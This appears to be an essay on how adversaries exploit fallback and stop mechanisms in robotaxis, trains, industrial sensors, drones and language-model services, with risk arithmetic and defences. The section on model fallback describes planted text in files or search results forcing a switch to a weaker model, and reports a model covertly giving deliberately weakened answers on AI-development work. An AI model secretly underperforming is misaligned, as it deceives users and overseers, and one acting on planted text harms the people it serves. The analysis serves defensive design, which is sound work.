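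Employers can push reviewers toward speed or care. Waymo measures its agents on both speed and accuracy, and it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, which encourages care. The car can reject advice that it judges unsafe, so a wrong answer doesn't always lead to a wrong action, but this check can fail. Blasting News, an Italian-language site, describes a case reported by US transport investigators in which an agent told a Waymo car to go past a school bus with its lights flashing. Its account doesn't give haste as the cause.

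According to Uber, the attacker in its 2022 security breach had a contractor's password and repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor didn't accept at first but eventually approved one, which let the attacker in. Flooding one person with requests can therefore succeed if they approve just one, even after refusing many others.

Coding agents ask for approval often enough to cause fatigue even without an attacker. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see. This doesn't prove that they approve carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the proposed actions were harmless. But someone who approved 93% of prompts without reading them would also approve about 93% of the harmful ones. The overall rate doesn't show how often users approve harmful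 actions, which is the rate that matters.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so fatigue may not fully explain the difference. Some of them had probably stopped checking every step and instead watched for the steps that mattered. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent if the user is watching and can react before a harmful step finishes.

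An operator could test whether reviewers are rushing by slipping requests into the queue that a careful reviewer should refuse. If reviewers refuse 95% of these on a quiet day but 60% during a flood, the queue may be short only because they are checking less carefully.

### Triage, limits, deposits and batches

Triage puts the most urgent requests first. In the blackout example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 cars are blocking a fire station or a junction, and the staff always answer them first. Those cars stand still only 17% of the time, while the figure for the rest rises from 65% to about 70%. This is a very good trade, although triage adds no capacity. The operator has to judge urgency by something an adversary can't easily fake. A car's location is harder to fake than a message marked "urgent", but an adversary can still choose to stop cars outside a fire station.

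Limits per source can keep one person from using up everyone's time. For example, a software project could accept one unconfirmed report a week from each account. That would slow down a careless sender, but a determined one could open 100 accounts. The project could instead make all new accounts share a single allowance, which would protect reporters with a good record. But an attacker could use up that allowance and shut out every honest newcomer, much as the shared limit in the old Wi-Fi rule let one attacker disconnect a whole network.

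Such limits work badly for robotaxis, because the car sending the requests isn't causing the trouble. If the operator stops answering a car after five requests, the car stays in the road, and the person who put out the boxes loses nothing. Limiting requests by location makes more sense. After several requests about one junction, the operator could send other cars around it until somebody has looked into the cause.

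A deposit makes senders pay for wasting reviewers' time. Suppose a project pays 1,000 dollars for a genuine flaw and takes a deposit of 50, which it returns if the report is good. A sender whose report has a probability $p$ of being right gains on average only if

$$1{,}000\,p > 50\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > 4.8\%.$$

Without the deposit, even a 1% chance is worth 10 dollars, far more than it costs to have a language model write the report. The deposit also reduces the leverage of an attacker who only wants to waste time. A hundred false reports would cost the attacker 5,000 dollars. If three reviewers each spend an hour on every report, and their time is worth 60 dollars an hour, the project loses 18,000 dollars, for a leverage of 3.6. Without a deposit, the leverage could be in the thousands.

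Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee but thought it would be too hostile for an open project and a nuisance to run. The objection is stronger when there is no reward, because a volunteer who is only half sure of a flaw would expect to lose 25 dollars by reporting it, and some genuine flaws would go unreported. Deposits suit a marketplace with paid researchers better than a volunteer project, and a car requesting guidance can't pay one.

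Batching lets one answer settle many requests. During a blackout, one person could confirm that the lights were out across a district, and the cars could stop sending requests about them. Moderators can likewise treat 10,000 reports of the same post as one case, which removes most of the benefit of mass reporting. But batching works only when the requests raise the same question. One person can't confirm for a whole district whether a cyclist is about to cross, because that depends on the junction and the moment.

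A wrong answer to a batch also does more damage than a wrong answer to one car. If an agent wrongly tells a whole district that a closed road is open, every car there may drive into it, so an adversary who can flood the staff has more to gain from a single hurried approval. A second person could check each batch answer before it goes out. For a batch of 50 cars, the answer and the check would together take two minutes of staff time, instead of the 50 minutes that separate answers would need.

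## Requiring corroboration before stopping

Human reviewers receive fewer false alarms if a system checks its evidence before it stops or asks for help. One way to check is corroboration, which requires independent sources of evidence to agree before a fallback. This makes stops harder to force, but an adversary who can block one source may be able to hide a real danger.

### The Polish stop signal

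Late on 25 August 2023, somebody near Szczecin in Poland began broadcasting "radio-stop", an emergency signal that halts trains. Railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem on their radios. More than 20 trains stopped at about 11:30 p.m., and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend. On Sunday, police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, on suspicion of sending the signal three times that morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Two days later, false signals stopped another 25 trains.

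The signal is three tones, sent twice. Der Spiegel's *Unbekannte bringen in Polen Dutzende Züge mit Radiosignalen zum Halt* explains that they open a valve in the train's air brakes. The receiver doesn't check who sent them. Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said that Polish radio and train forums had described the method for years and that even "teenagers trolling" could use it.

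Poland decided to introduce the signal after a crash near Otłoczyn in 1980, according to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in a Polish railway magazine. A freight train had set off without permission towards an oncoming passenger train. The signallers knew but had no way to stop either train, and 67 people died. After the crash, it made sense to give staff a signal that stops every train immediately.

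False signals were common long before 2023. The rail regulator recorded between 482 and 709 a year from 2018 to 2022, and noted in its 2018 report that thieves of gravel, crushed stone and fuel sometimes used the signal to stop trains. From 2012 to mid-2017, according to the state auditor, the signal prevented 58 accidents, while the railway company recorded 1,873 unauthorised uses, or about 32 for every accident prevented. If each unauthorised signal delayed five trains by ten minutes, the railway lost about 27 train-hours per accident prevented. Preventing an accident was well worth that delay, so ignoring the signal would have been a mistake.

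### Who sent it, and is it true?

Authentication proves who sent a signal, while corroboration checks the signal against independent evidence. Poland has mostly pursued authentication. In a reply to parliament, the infrastructure ministry wrote that the railway company would study a stop signal that is harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). It also expected a new digital radio system to encode the signal, which should prevent unauthorised use. The system covered about 1,600 km of line, and a project to install it on about 13,800 km was under way, but the ministry couldn't give a completion date.

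The old system has to keep running in the meantime, and an attacker can use it for as long as trains respond to it. In April 2025, Poland's security agency, ABW (2025), announced the arrest of a man in Wrocław who it said had been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year.

Even a perfectly coded signal can be false, because someone could steal a radio or an honest signaller could make a mistake. Authentication can also exclude people with a good reason to stop a train. Daniel Feenberg, a reader of Schneier's blog, gave the example of *The Railway Children*, in which children wave a red flag to prevent a crash. A cardboard box has no sender to authenticate, so a car can only check it against other evidence.

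The Polish railway seeks corroboration only after the trains have stopped. Ireneusz Merchel, then its head, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the signaller and the driver immediately contact each other to check whether the signal came from their area. If it didn't, the trains move on within minutes. This shortens the recovery time without weakening the response to a real danger. It helps less against someone who keeps transmitting, as happened near Szczecin, where the disruption lasted about two and a half hours. It also works only where stopping is safe, and stopping a car on a motorway often isn't.

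Corroboration helps only if the second source could detect the danger in question. In November 2025, a bomb broke a rail under a Polish freight train. According to UA.News' *11 trains passed damaged tracks after explosion in Poland*, the driver heard a faint sound and assumed it came from the overhead line. He checked the line and his instruments, found nothing wrong and carried on. Those checks could reveal an electrical fault but not a broken rail. Eleven trains then crossed the damage, and the gap in the rail grew to 1.16 metres.

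The same problem arises in Steinberg and Gal's warehouse. A robot can detect a false announcement of overheating by checking the motor's temperature, but it may have no second sensor to confirm a trapped worker's shout. If it required two sources before stopping, it would keep moving while the worker was trapped.

### Voting rules

Chemical plants and other dangerous industrial sites have safety systems that shut down a process when, for instance, the pressure gets too high. Engineers often give such a system several sensors, called channels, and a voting rule for how many must raise an alarm before the system acts.

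Suppose that each channel gives a false alarm with probability $f = 0.001$ when there is no danger, and misses a real danger with probability $m = 0.01$. Suppose also that the channels' errors are independent. If the system stops when either of two channels alarms, it gives a false alarm with probability $1-(1-f)^2$ and misses a danger only if both channels miss it, with probability $m^2$. If both must alarm, the probabilities are $f^2$ and $1-(1-m)^2$. If any two of three must alarm, a false stop requires false alarms from exactly two channels or from all three:

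$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3.$$

The formula for a missed danger is the same with $m$ in place of $f$.

| The system stops if | False stops | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel alarms | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Either of two alarms | about 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Both of two alarm | 0.000001 | about 0.02 |
| Two of three alarm | about 0.000003 | about 0.0003 |

With two channels, the designer has to accept more false stops to get fewer missed ones, or the reverse. Adding a third channel and requiring two alarms before stopping reduces both. If the system makes one decision a minute for ten hours a day, a single channel causes a false stop every day or two, while the two-of-three rule causes one about every 18 months.

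### An adversary who controls one channel

The arithmetic changes if an adversary controls one channel and can make it always alarm or never alarm.

| The system stops if | False stops with one channel held on | Missed dangers with one channel held off |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two alarms | 1 | 0.01 |
| Both of two alarm | 0.001 | 1 |
| Two of three alarm | about 0.002 | about 0.02 |

If the adversary keeps one of three channels in alarm, a false alarm from either of the others is enough to stop the system. False stops become about 670 times more likely, and the system from the previous example stops needlessly about once a day. That is a serious nuisance, but the adversary can't choose when the system stops without controlling a second channel, whereas one channel would be enough if stopping took only one alarm.

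If the adversary holds one of three channels off, the system detects a danger only when both of the others do. It then misses about 67 times as many dangers as it would with all three channels working, though the probability of a miss is still only about 2%. If the system has just two channels and requires both to detect a danger, silencing one makes it miss every danger.

More generally, suppose a system has $n$ channels and stops when $k$ of them alarm. An adversary needs to control $k$ channels to force a stop, and $n-k+1$ to hide a danger. Since these numbers add up to $n+1$, requiring one more alarm for a fixed $n$ makes stops harder to force but lets the adversary hide a danger by silencing one fewer channel. Two of three is a balanced choice, since either attack requires two channels.

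That balance may still be wrong for a particular system. Unlike a vandal, who wants to cause stops, a saboteur may want a real danger to go unnoticed. The earlier ceiling on losses from false triggers doesn't limit the harm a saboteur can do, because the saboteur can create the danger after silencing the channel. A silenced channel is also harder to notice than one that alarms constantly, because its output matches that of the other channels until something goes wrong. Operators therefore need to test channels regularly by simulating a danger.

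### When the channels share a cause of error

These figures also assume that no single cause affects several channels. Suppose instead that 5% of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply. The probability of a false stop under the two-of-three rule then rises nearly 18-fold, from 0.000003 to about 0.00005. The probability of a missed danger rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0008. Adding channels with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause now accounts for almost all the false stops.

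An adversary can look for a single cause that misleads both sources. Two cameras of the same model will probably both record a projected image of a pedestrian clearly, and two detectors trained on the same pictures may both mistake it for a person.

Repeated readings from one sensor are even less independent. Radar waves can bounce off a wall or a parked car and produce a ghost, a detection where there is no object. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024), a study that involved no attacker, reports that ghosts caused 40% to 60% of the false detections in scenes where they occurred. The wall is still there a moment later, so requiring a second detection from the same radar may not remove the ghost.

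If the system stops only when a projected image lasts longer, it will filter out flickers and random noise, but an attacker can still trigger a stop by leaving the projector on.

### Agreement between a car's sensors

A car can combine its sensors by late fusion, in which the software finds objects separately in each sensor's data and then compares the results, and a designer can apply an explicit voting rule to those results. In early fusion, the software merges the data first, and a neural network finds objects in the combined data. The network may have learned to rely mostly on one sensor, so a car with three kinds of sensor doesn't necessarily need two of them to agree. Voting is impossible for some information, such as the color of a traffic light, which only a camera can detect.

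An attacker can also target several sensors at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attacker who projects an infrared image for the camera and injects matching points into the lidar data. They placed false cars and pedestrians 20 to 40 metres ahead in 400 recorded street scenes. An early-fusion system detected 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians.

The attack worked because the false image and the false points lined up. The software combines the data by calculating which pixel corresponds to each lidar point and attaching the camera's information to that point. An attacker therefore needs to estimate how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other. Both false signals must also arrive in the same cycle, which lasts about a tenth of a second, and stay aligned while the car moves.

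Khan and Hasan inserted the false image and points directly into the recordings, using real cars and pedestrians from other scenes as templates. A physical attack might produce much cruder data. They also didn't report how often the lidar points worked without the camera image. PointPillars, the detection network they used, was originally designed for lidar alone, so the points might have been enough. The experiment shows that agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object exists, but it doesn't show how much harder the second sensor makes the attack.

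Sensors can also authenticate their own signals. *SoK*, the 2025 review of sensor attacks, lists lidars that give their pulses a recognisable pattern and radars that vary their frequencies at random. Both methods make it hard for an attacker to imitate an echo. But as with the coded railway signal, a genuine echo can still mislead, as in the mirror attacks described earlier.

The review also covers groups of cars that compare what they detect. The comparison could expose an attack aimed at one car's lidar, because the other cars wouldn't record the false points. It would be less useful against a projected pedestrian, which every passing camera can record. An attacker could also send false reports from an invented car, so the cars would have to authenticate one another first.

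*SoK*, a 2026 survey of attacks on sensor fusion, concludes that current fusion methods cannot handle attacks on the raw data or inconsistencies between separate detections. It adds that most defences target a narrow range of attacks.

### Detectors for phantom objects

Nassi and colleagues also built a detector for projected images like those that made a Tesla brake. They designed it to use only the camera image because the car had braked despite its other sensors.

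Their detector, GhostBusters, examines each road sign with four small neural networks:

- The context network receives the area around the sign and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for unusual textures, such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The light network checks whether the brightness is unusual, since a projected sign emits more light than a real one.
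- The depth network uses the way the scene shifts as the car moves to estimate how far away its parts are.

A fifth network combines their results and decides whether the sign is real. The researchers trained it on real signs filmed in city streets at night and on signs projected onto nine different surfaces. In testing, it caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained to do the whole job caught 97.6%. When the researchers added GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors, the attack's average success rate fell from about 90% to less than 1%.

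This is a very good result, but the test was too small to show that a car can safely ignore every sign GhostBusters rejects. It used 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 1,700. A fleet of cars passes far more than 1,700 signs, and wrongly ignoring one stop sign could cause a crash.

*EyeDAS* (2022) describes a similar detector that separates flat pictures from solid objects by comparing evidence from blurring, sharpness, colour and edges. It protected most of the seven object detectors tested, even at a setting that let through every real object in the test.

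*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) identifies lidar phantoms by checking for shadows. A solid object blocks laser pulses and leaves a shadow, an area behind it with few or no lidar points. Injected points don't block anything, so the lidar still records whatever is behind them.

The shadow check can accept a phantom if the lidar data already has a gap behind the phantom, because the gap looks like a shadow. It can also reject a real object if something larger stands behind it, because the lidar records points from the larger object where the shadow would be. A person standing in front of a lorry might therefore look like a phantom.

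### Attackers who know about the detector

Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters against eight kinds of attack by someone with full knowledge of its networks. On average, the committee of networks was more than 50% more accurate than its individual members. An attacker has to mislead several networks at once, and projecting an image onto a wall doesn't change the wall's shape. But the protection is weaker for road signs than it would be for pedestrians, because real signs are also flat.

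*PHANTOM* (2025) describes another kind of phantom, a distorted picture on the road that a camera-based detector mistakes for a vehicle from the right angle. Paint doesn't glow like a projection, so checking for unusual brightness would probably be less useful. The researchers argue that existing defences are impractical, and that training a detector on such pictures can't cover every shape and angle. But the picture is flat, so a lidar could expose it, and it may stop looking like a vehicle as the camera moves.

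An attacker who knows how *Shadow-Catcher* works could place a phantom where the lidar already has a gap, or park a lorry behind a real obstacle so that the car ignores the obstacle. An attacker might also shine a projector at a real stop sign so that GhostBusters rejects it. If a detector can cancel braking, making it reject real objects has the same effect as holding a channel off. Researchers should test whether attackers can make real objects look false as well as make phantoms look real.

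### How long a car can wait

A car has to finish checking while it still has enough room to stop. If an object appears at distance $D$, the car travels at speed $v$ and it can brake at a constant rate $a$, the time available for checking is

$$t = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 60 km/h with a braking distance of 20 metres has 2.4 seconds to check an object 60 metres ahead before it must brake, but only 0.3 seconds to check the child 25 metres ahead in the earlier example. If it spent half a second checking, it would hit the child at about 24 km/h. At 108 km/h, it couldn't stop in time for an object 60 metres ahead even if it braked immediately.

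Waiting for new evidence usually delays corroboration more than computation does. GhostBusters needs about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a powerful graphics processor, but a lidar that completes ten scans a second needs at least 0.2 seconds to confirm a detection in two further scans. That would use up most of the time available at 25 metres.

A designer could require more evidence for distant objects than for close ones, but an attacker who can choose where a phantom appears will then put it close to the car. At short range, agreement between different sensors is more useful than repeated readings from one. A camera and a lidar can record the same spot at nearly the same moment, so an attacker has to mislead both at once.

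## Degrading in steps instead of stopping

A car that waits to confirm a danger before braking may not have enough room left to stop, but it can slow down while it checks. At 40 km/h, its braking distance is about nine metres, so it has almost 1.5 seconds to check an object 25 metres ahead, compared with 0.3 seconds at 60 km/h. Slowing down is the first step of graded degradation, in which a system responds to doubt with increasingly restrictive modes instead of one full stop. Weak evidence then causes only a minor disruption, so an adversary who imitates a danger poorly gains much less.

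### A ladder for a car

Suppose that response $i$ costs $C_i$ if there is no danger, and that harm $H_i$ still occurs if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is $p$, the car should choose the response with the lowest expected loss,

$$(1-p)\,C_i + p\,H_i.$$

It should therefore move up from response $i$ to the next one when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{i+1}-C_i}{H_i-H_{i+1}}.$$

The figures in the table are invented, except the costs of carrying on and stopping, which come from the earlier example. Stopping in the lane comes last because it is the quickest way to stop but blocks the road.

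| Response | Cost if there is no danger | Harm if the danger is real | Chosen once the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
| Slow down | 1 | 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Slow down and widen the gap ahead | 2 | 300,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Change lane | 5 | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Pull over | 30 | 50,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Stop in the lane | 100 | 0 | about 1 in 700 |

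The weak trigger in that example raised the probability of danger to about 1 in 10,000, just enough to cause a full stop costing 100. With the ladder, the car changes lanes instead, which costs 5. If each trigger costs the adversary 1, the leverage falls from 100 to 5. The adversary now needs evidence about 14 times stronger to make the car stop in its lane.

The operator benefits even without an adversary. At 1 in 10,000, changing lanes has an expected loss of about 20, including harm from the occasional real danger, compared with 100 for stopping.

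But the ladder also makes the car respond to triggers it would otherwise have ignored. A trigger that raises the probability to only 1 in 100,000 would not have stopped the simpler car. With the ladder, the car slows down and widens its gap, a loss of 2. Fifty such triggers do as much damage as one needless stop, so an adversary with a trigger that is very weak but very easy to produce does better against the ladder.

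### Keeping one source from holding the car down

The estimated loss from each step depends on the car soon returning to normal. If the car leaves a mode automatically once the evidence fades, an adversary has to keep supplying evidence to keep the car in that mode. If the probability of danger starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every five seconds after the last suspicious reading, it falls below the lane-change threshold of 1 in 50,000 after about 12 seconds. A car that has to wait for a remote operator could lose minutes to the same trigger.

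If the car enters and leaves a mode at the same threshold, an adversary could also keep the probability close to 1 in 50,000 and make the car weave between lanes. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means setting a lower threshold for leaving a mode than for entering it. If the car returns to its lane only when the probability falls below 1 in 100,000, each triggered fallback lasts about five seconds longer, but small fluctuations no longer make the car change lanes.

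The designer can also limit how long one source can restrict the car without support from another. If a single camera can slow the car for at most two minutes an hour, an adversary who controls that camera can restrict the car only about 3% of the time. Limiting how many requests one sender can put to human reviewers applies the same idea. Once the limit is reached, the car should check another source or take another route. If it simply ignored the camera, an adversary could use up the allowance and then create a real hazard. The limit should not apply when a person is standing in front of the car.

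Isolation, which the old Wi-Fi rule lacked, limits how many machines or users one trigger affects. If one car reports a blocked junction, the operator can slow that car and wait for a second report before slowing the rest of the fleet.

### What vehicle rules require

The minimal risk condition in the SAE standard requires the car to stop, so it covers only the top of the ladder.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted international rules on automated driving. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles' performance on the road, UN News (2026) reports. One of the rules is Regulation 185, whose drafters relied more on these duties than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a meeting report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs.

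The regulation requires manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition" that it needed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached this condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or when conflicts with other road users occurred on the way. If the final text has the same gap, an adversary could repeatedly force cars to stop in unsafe places without causing a reportable failure.

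SAE's comment covers where and how a vehicle stops, not whether someone caused the stop on purpose. Deliberate interference falls mainly under an older UN rule, Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. Its list of threats includes spoofed positioning messages and denial of service over communication channels, but placing a cardboard box beside the road to make a vehicle stop fits neither category.

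The new regulation also has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and the drafters revised the guidance on it in May 2026. That may be the more useful provision, because a car that stops for a harmless box disrupts traffic no matter who put the box there. Regulators could ask manufacturers to report the trigger, location and recovery time of every fallback, which would give them evidence of an attack without first having to prove intent.

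### Passing a request to another model

Some language-model services now have a step between answering and refusing. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model can answer it instead. Anthropic introduced this fallback in June 2026 because, according to its launch announcement, an answer from the weaker model is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

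The response depends on the subject of the request. Fable 5 currently passes flagged biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Opus 5.5 does the same and also passes some requests about building advanced language models to Opus 5. But it blocks outright any attempts to extract its internal reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

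In Anthropic's apps, the switch is on by default and the user sees a notice. Developers who build on the models have to turn it on themselves, or they receive a refusal.

The only fallback rate in these documents is the launch figure for Fable 5, less than 5% of sessions. Three weeks later, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It acknowledged this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) but gave no new rate. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's help page says only that most requests are unaffected. An average also hides large differences between users, since Anthropic tells people who do security work to expect high fallback rates. It now offers them looser safeguards if they pass an identity check, in three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

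Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it considers probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A large margin is easier to justify when the intervention is less disruptive for users. If an answer from the weaker model is a tenth as disruptive as a refusal and prevents the same harm, the threshold for intervening should be about a tenth as high, which means users face milder but more frequent interruptions.

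An attacker may be able to force the switch to the fallback, because the classifiers also check text from files and search results. If a planted passage triggers them, the user still gets an answer, which is clearly better than a refusal. Nobody appears to have measured and published how easily an attacker can force the switch.

The design handles recovery less well. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The passage that caused the switch may still be there and trigger another, although editing the earlier message often helps. For developers, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. This avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. The rule applies only to that conversation, so a poisoned web page doesn't affect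 a user's other conversations unless it enters them too.

The intermediate step can also fail under load. If the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the user gets the original refusal. Suppose a developer's application normally has 20 flagged requests a minute, and the developer has reserved capacity for 50. If planted text on a popular page raises the number to 200, 150 of them end in refusals. Affected conversations also keep using the fallback model, which adds to the load.

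The victim may also have to pay for the refusal. Anthropic charges for some refusals, including biology refusals issued before any output, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. When a planted document triggers one of these, the developer whose application read the document is charged.

Fable 5's original invisible safeguards were also a lesser mode. Fortune reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers when it detected work on advanced AI development. Hiding the mode raises a question of honesty, and it also makes recovery much harder, because users don't know to rephrase the request or try another model.

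### Drones that researchers steered through their fallback

Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, used the fallback modes of consumer drones to take control of them. They wanted to move hostile drones away from places such as airports, because jamming a drone's signals can make it hover, and a drone carrying explosives is still dangerous if it hovers over its target.

The drones followed a planned route using GPS. When one lost the satellite signal, it stopped and hovered using its other sensors. This is sensible between buildings, where signals often fade. The researchers transmitted a stronger fake signal, which first made the drone lose the real one and hover. The effect after that depended on how the drone recovered.

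| Drone | What it did when a signal returned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 | Hovered using GPS | Moved within about 19° of the intended direction |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovered using GPS | Moved within 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Resumed its route | Moved within 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Stayed in its fallback mode until the pilot acted | Could not be steered in that mode |

The results for the first three drones come from ten flights each. The two DJI drones treated the fake signal as a recovered one and used it to hold position. If the fake position drifted east, the drone behaved as if wind were blowing it east and flew west to compensate. The researchers could steer it in any direction without knowing its route. The drone was easier to steer while hovering, the mode meant to keep it safely in place, than in its normal mode.

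The Parrot drone took about a minute to accept the fake signal and then resumed its flight plan. The researchers faked a position 20 metres south of its destination, so it flew north. They had to know or work out this drone's destination to steer it in a chosen direction.

The Phantom 4 also used GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, which at first kept it from accepting the fake GPS signal. That protection lasted only until the researchers jammed GLONASS. The drone then recovered using their fake GPS signal, the only one left.

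The 3DR Solo avoids this problem by never recovering automatically. That protects it from steering but makes denial of service easy, because one burst of interference ends the flight plan until the pilot intervenes. In the researchers' scenario, the defenders also jam the remote control, so the pilot can't intervene.

To steer the Solo, the researchers had to avoid triggering its fallback. Ten times a second, the drone compares its GPS speed with the speed estimated from its motion sensors. Each mismatch adds one to a counter, each match subtracts one, and the drone enters its fallback mode when the counter reaches ten. In simulation, the researchers repeatedly made the false position jump, then let it follow the drone's real movement until the counter fell. The simulated drone moved within 9° of the intended direction. This method requires a fake signal that closely matches the real one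 at the start, which is harder and more expensive to produce than one that doesn't.

A stricter counter would have caught the jumps sooner, but Noh and colleagues note that it would also interrupt many ordinary flights among tall buildings. Their findings cover only four drone models, all of them old. In the later *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues wrote that little was known about how drones respond to spoofing in real conditions, especially when they also have cameras.

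The experiment is still a strong counterexample to the idea that a lesser mode always limits the damage. An adversary may want the lesser mode itself because it is predictable. A robber could use a weak trigger to make a robotaxi pull over in a quiet street. An attacker could force a switch to a weaker language model because it is easier to mislead, though for Claude this is speculation.

Automatic recovery is also safe only if the adversary can't supply the evidence that triggers it. A returning GPS signal may be fake, so a drone should check the new position against its motion sensors or camera before relying on GPS again. Similarly, a car should not speed up just because a suspect sensor has stopped reporting an obstacle.

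### What the extra modes cost

A car that either drives or stops has two transitions to test. The ladder above has six modes, counting normal driving, and 30 possible transitions between them. If the car can move only one step at a time, except to stop in an emergency, there are still 14. Developers need to test each one with different speeds, roads and faults, and an adversary can look for the one they tested least.

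Language-model services have a similar problem, because an application may behave differently when another model takes over halfway through a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes the institute's testing tool, which records which model produced each answer. Without that record, a test of Fable 5 could partly measure Opus 4.8. Recording the active mode is easy, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations to test. A designer should probably start with two or three modes and add another only if it clearly reduces the harm.

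An adversary may also hold a system in a weaker mode for a long time without anyone noticing. A robotaxi stuck across a junction soon attracts attention, whereas one that drives at 40 km/h instead of 60 may not. If an adversary slows 30 cars this way all day, the operator loses as much driving distance as if 10 cars had stood still. Operators should therefore track how long their machines spend in each mode, as well as how often they stop.

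The most serious objection is that a lesser mode can be more dangerous than the mode above or below it. Changing lane because of a phantom can cause a real collision. Suppose each lane change has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a crash with a loss of 1,000,000. This adds 20 to the expected loss of changing lane, which rises from 20 to 40 when the probability of danger is 1 in 10,000. Slowing down and widening the gap has an expected loss of 32, so the car should stay in its lane.

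Stopping is also risky, especially on a motorway. If stopping in the lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a rear-end crash that costs 500,000, the expected cost of stopping rises from 100 to 600. The car should then stop only if the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 90, instead of 1 in 700. A motorway therefore needs different fallback steps from a city street, and an adversary will look for places where the car uses the wrong ones.
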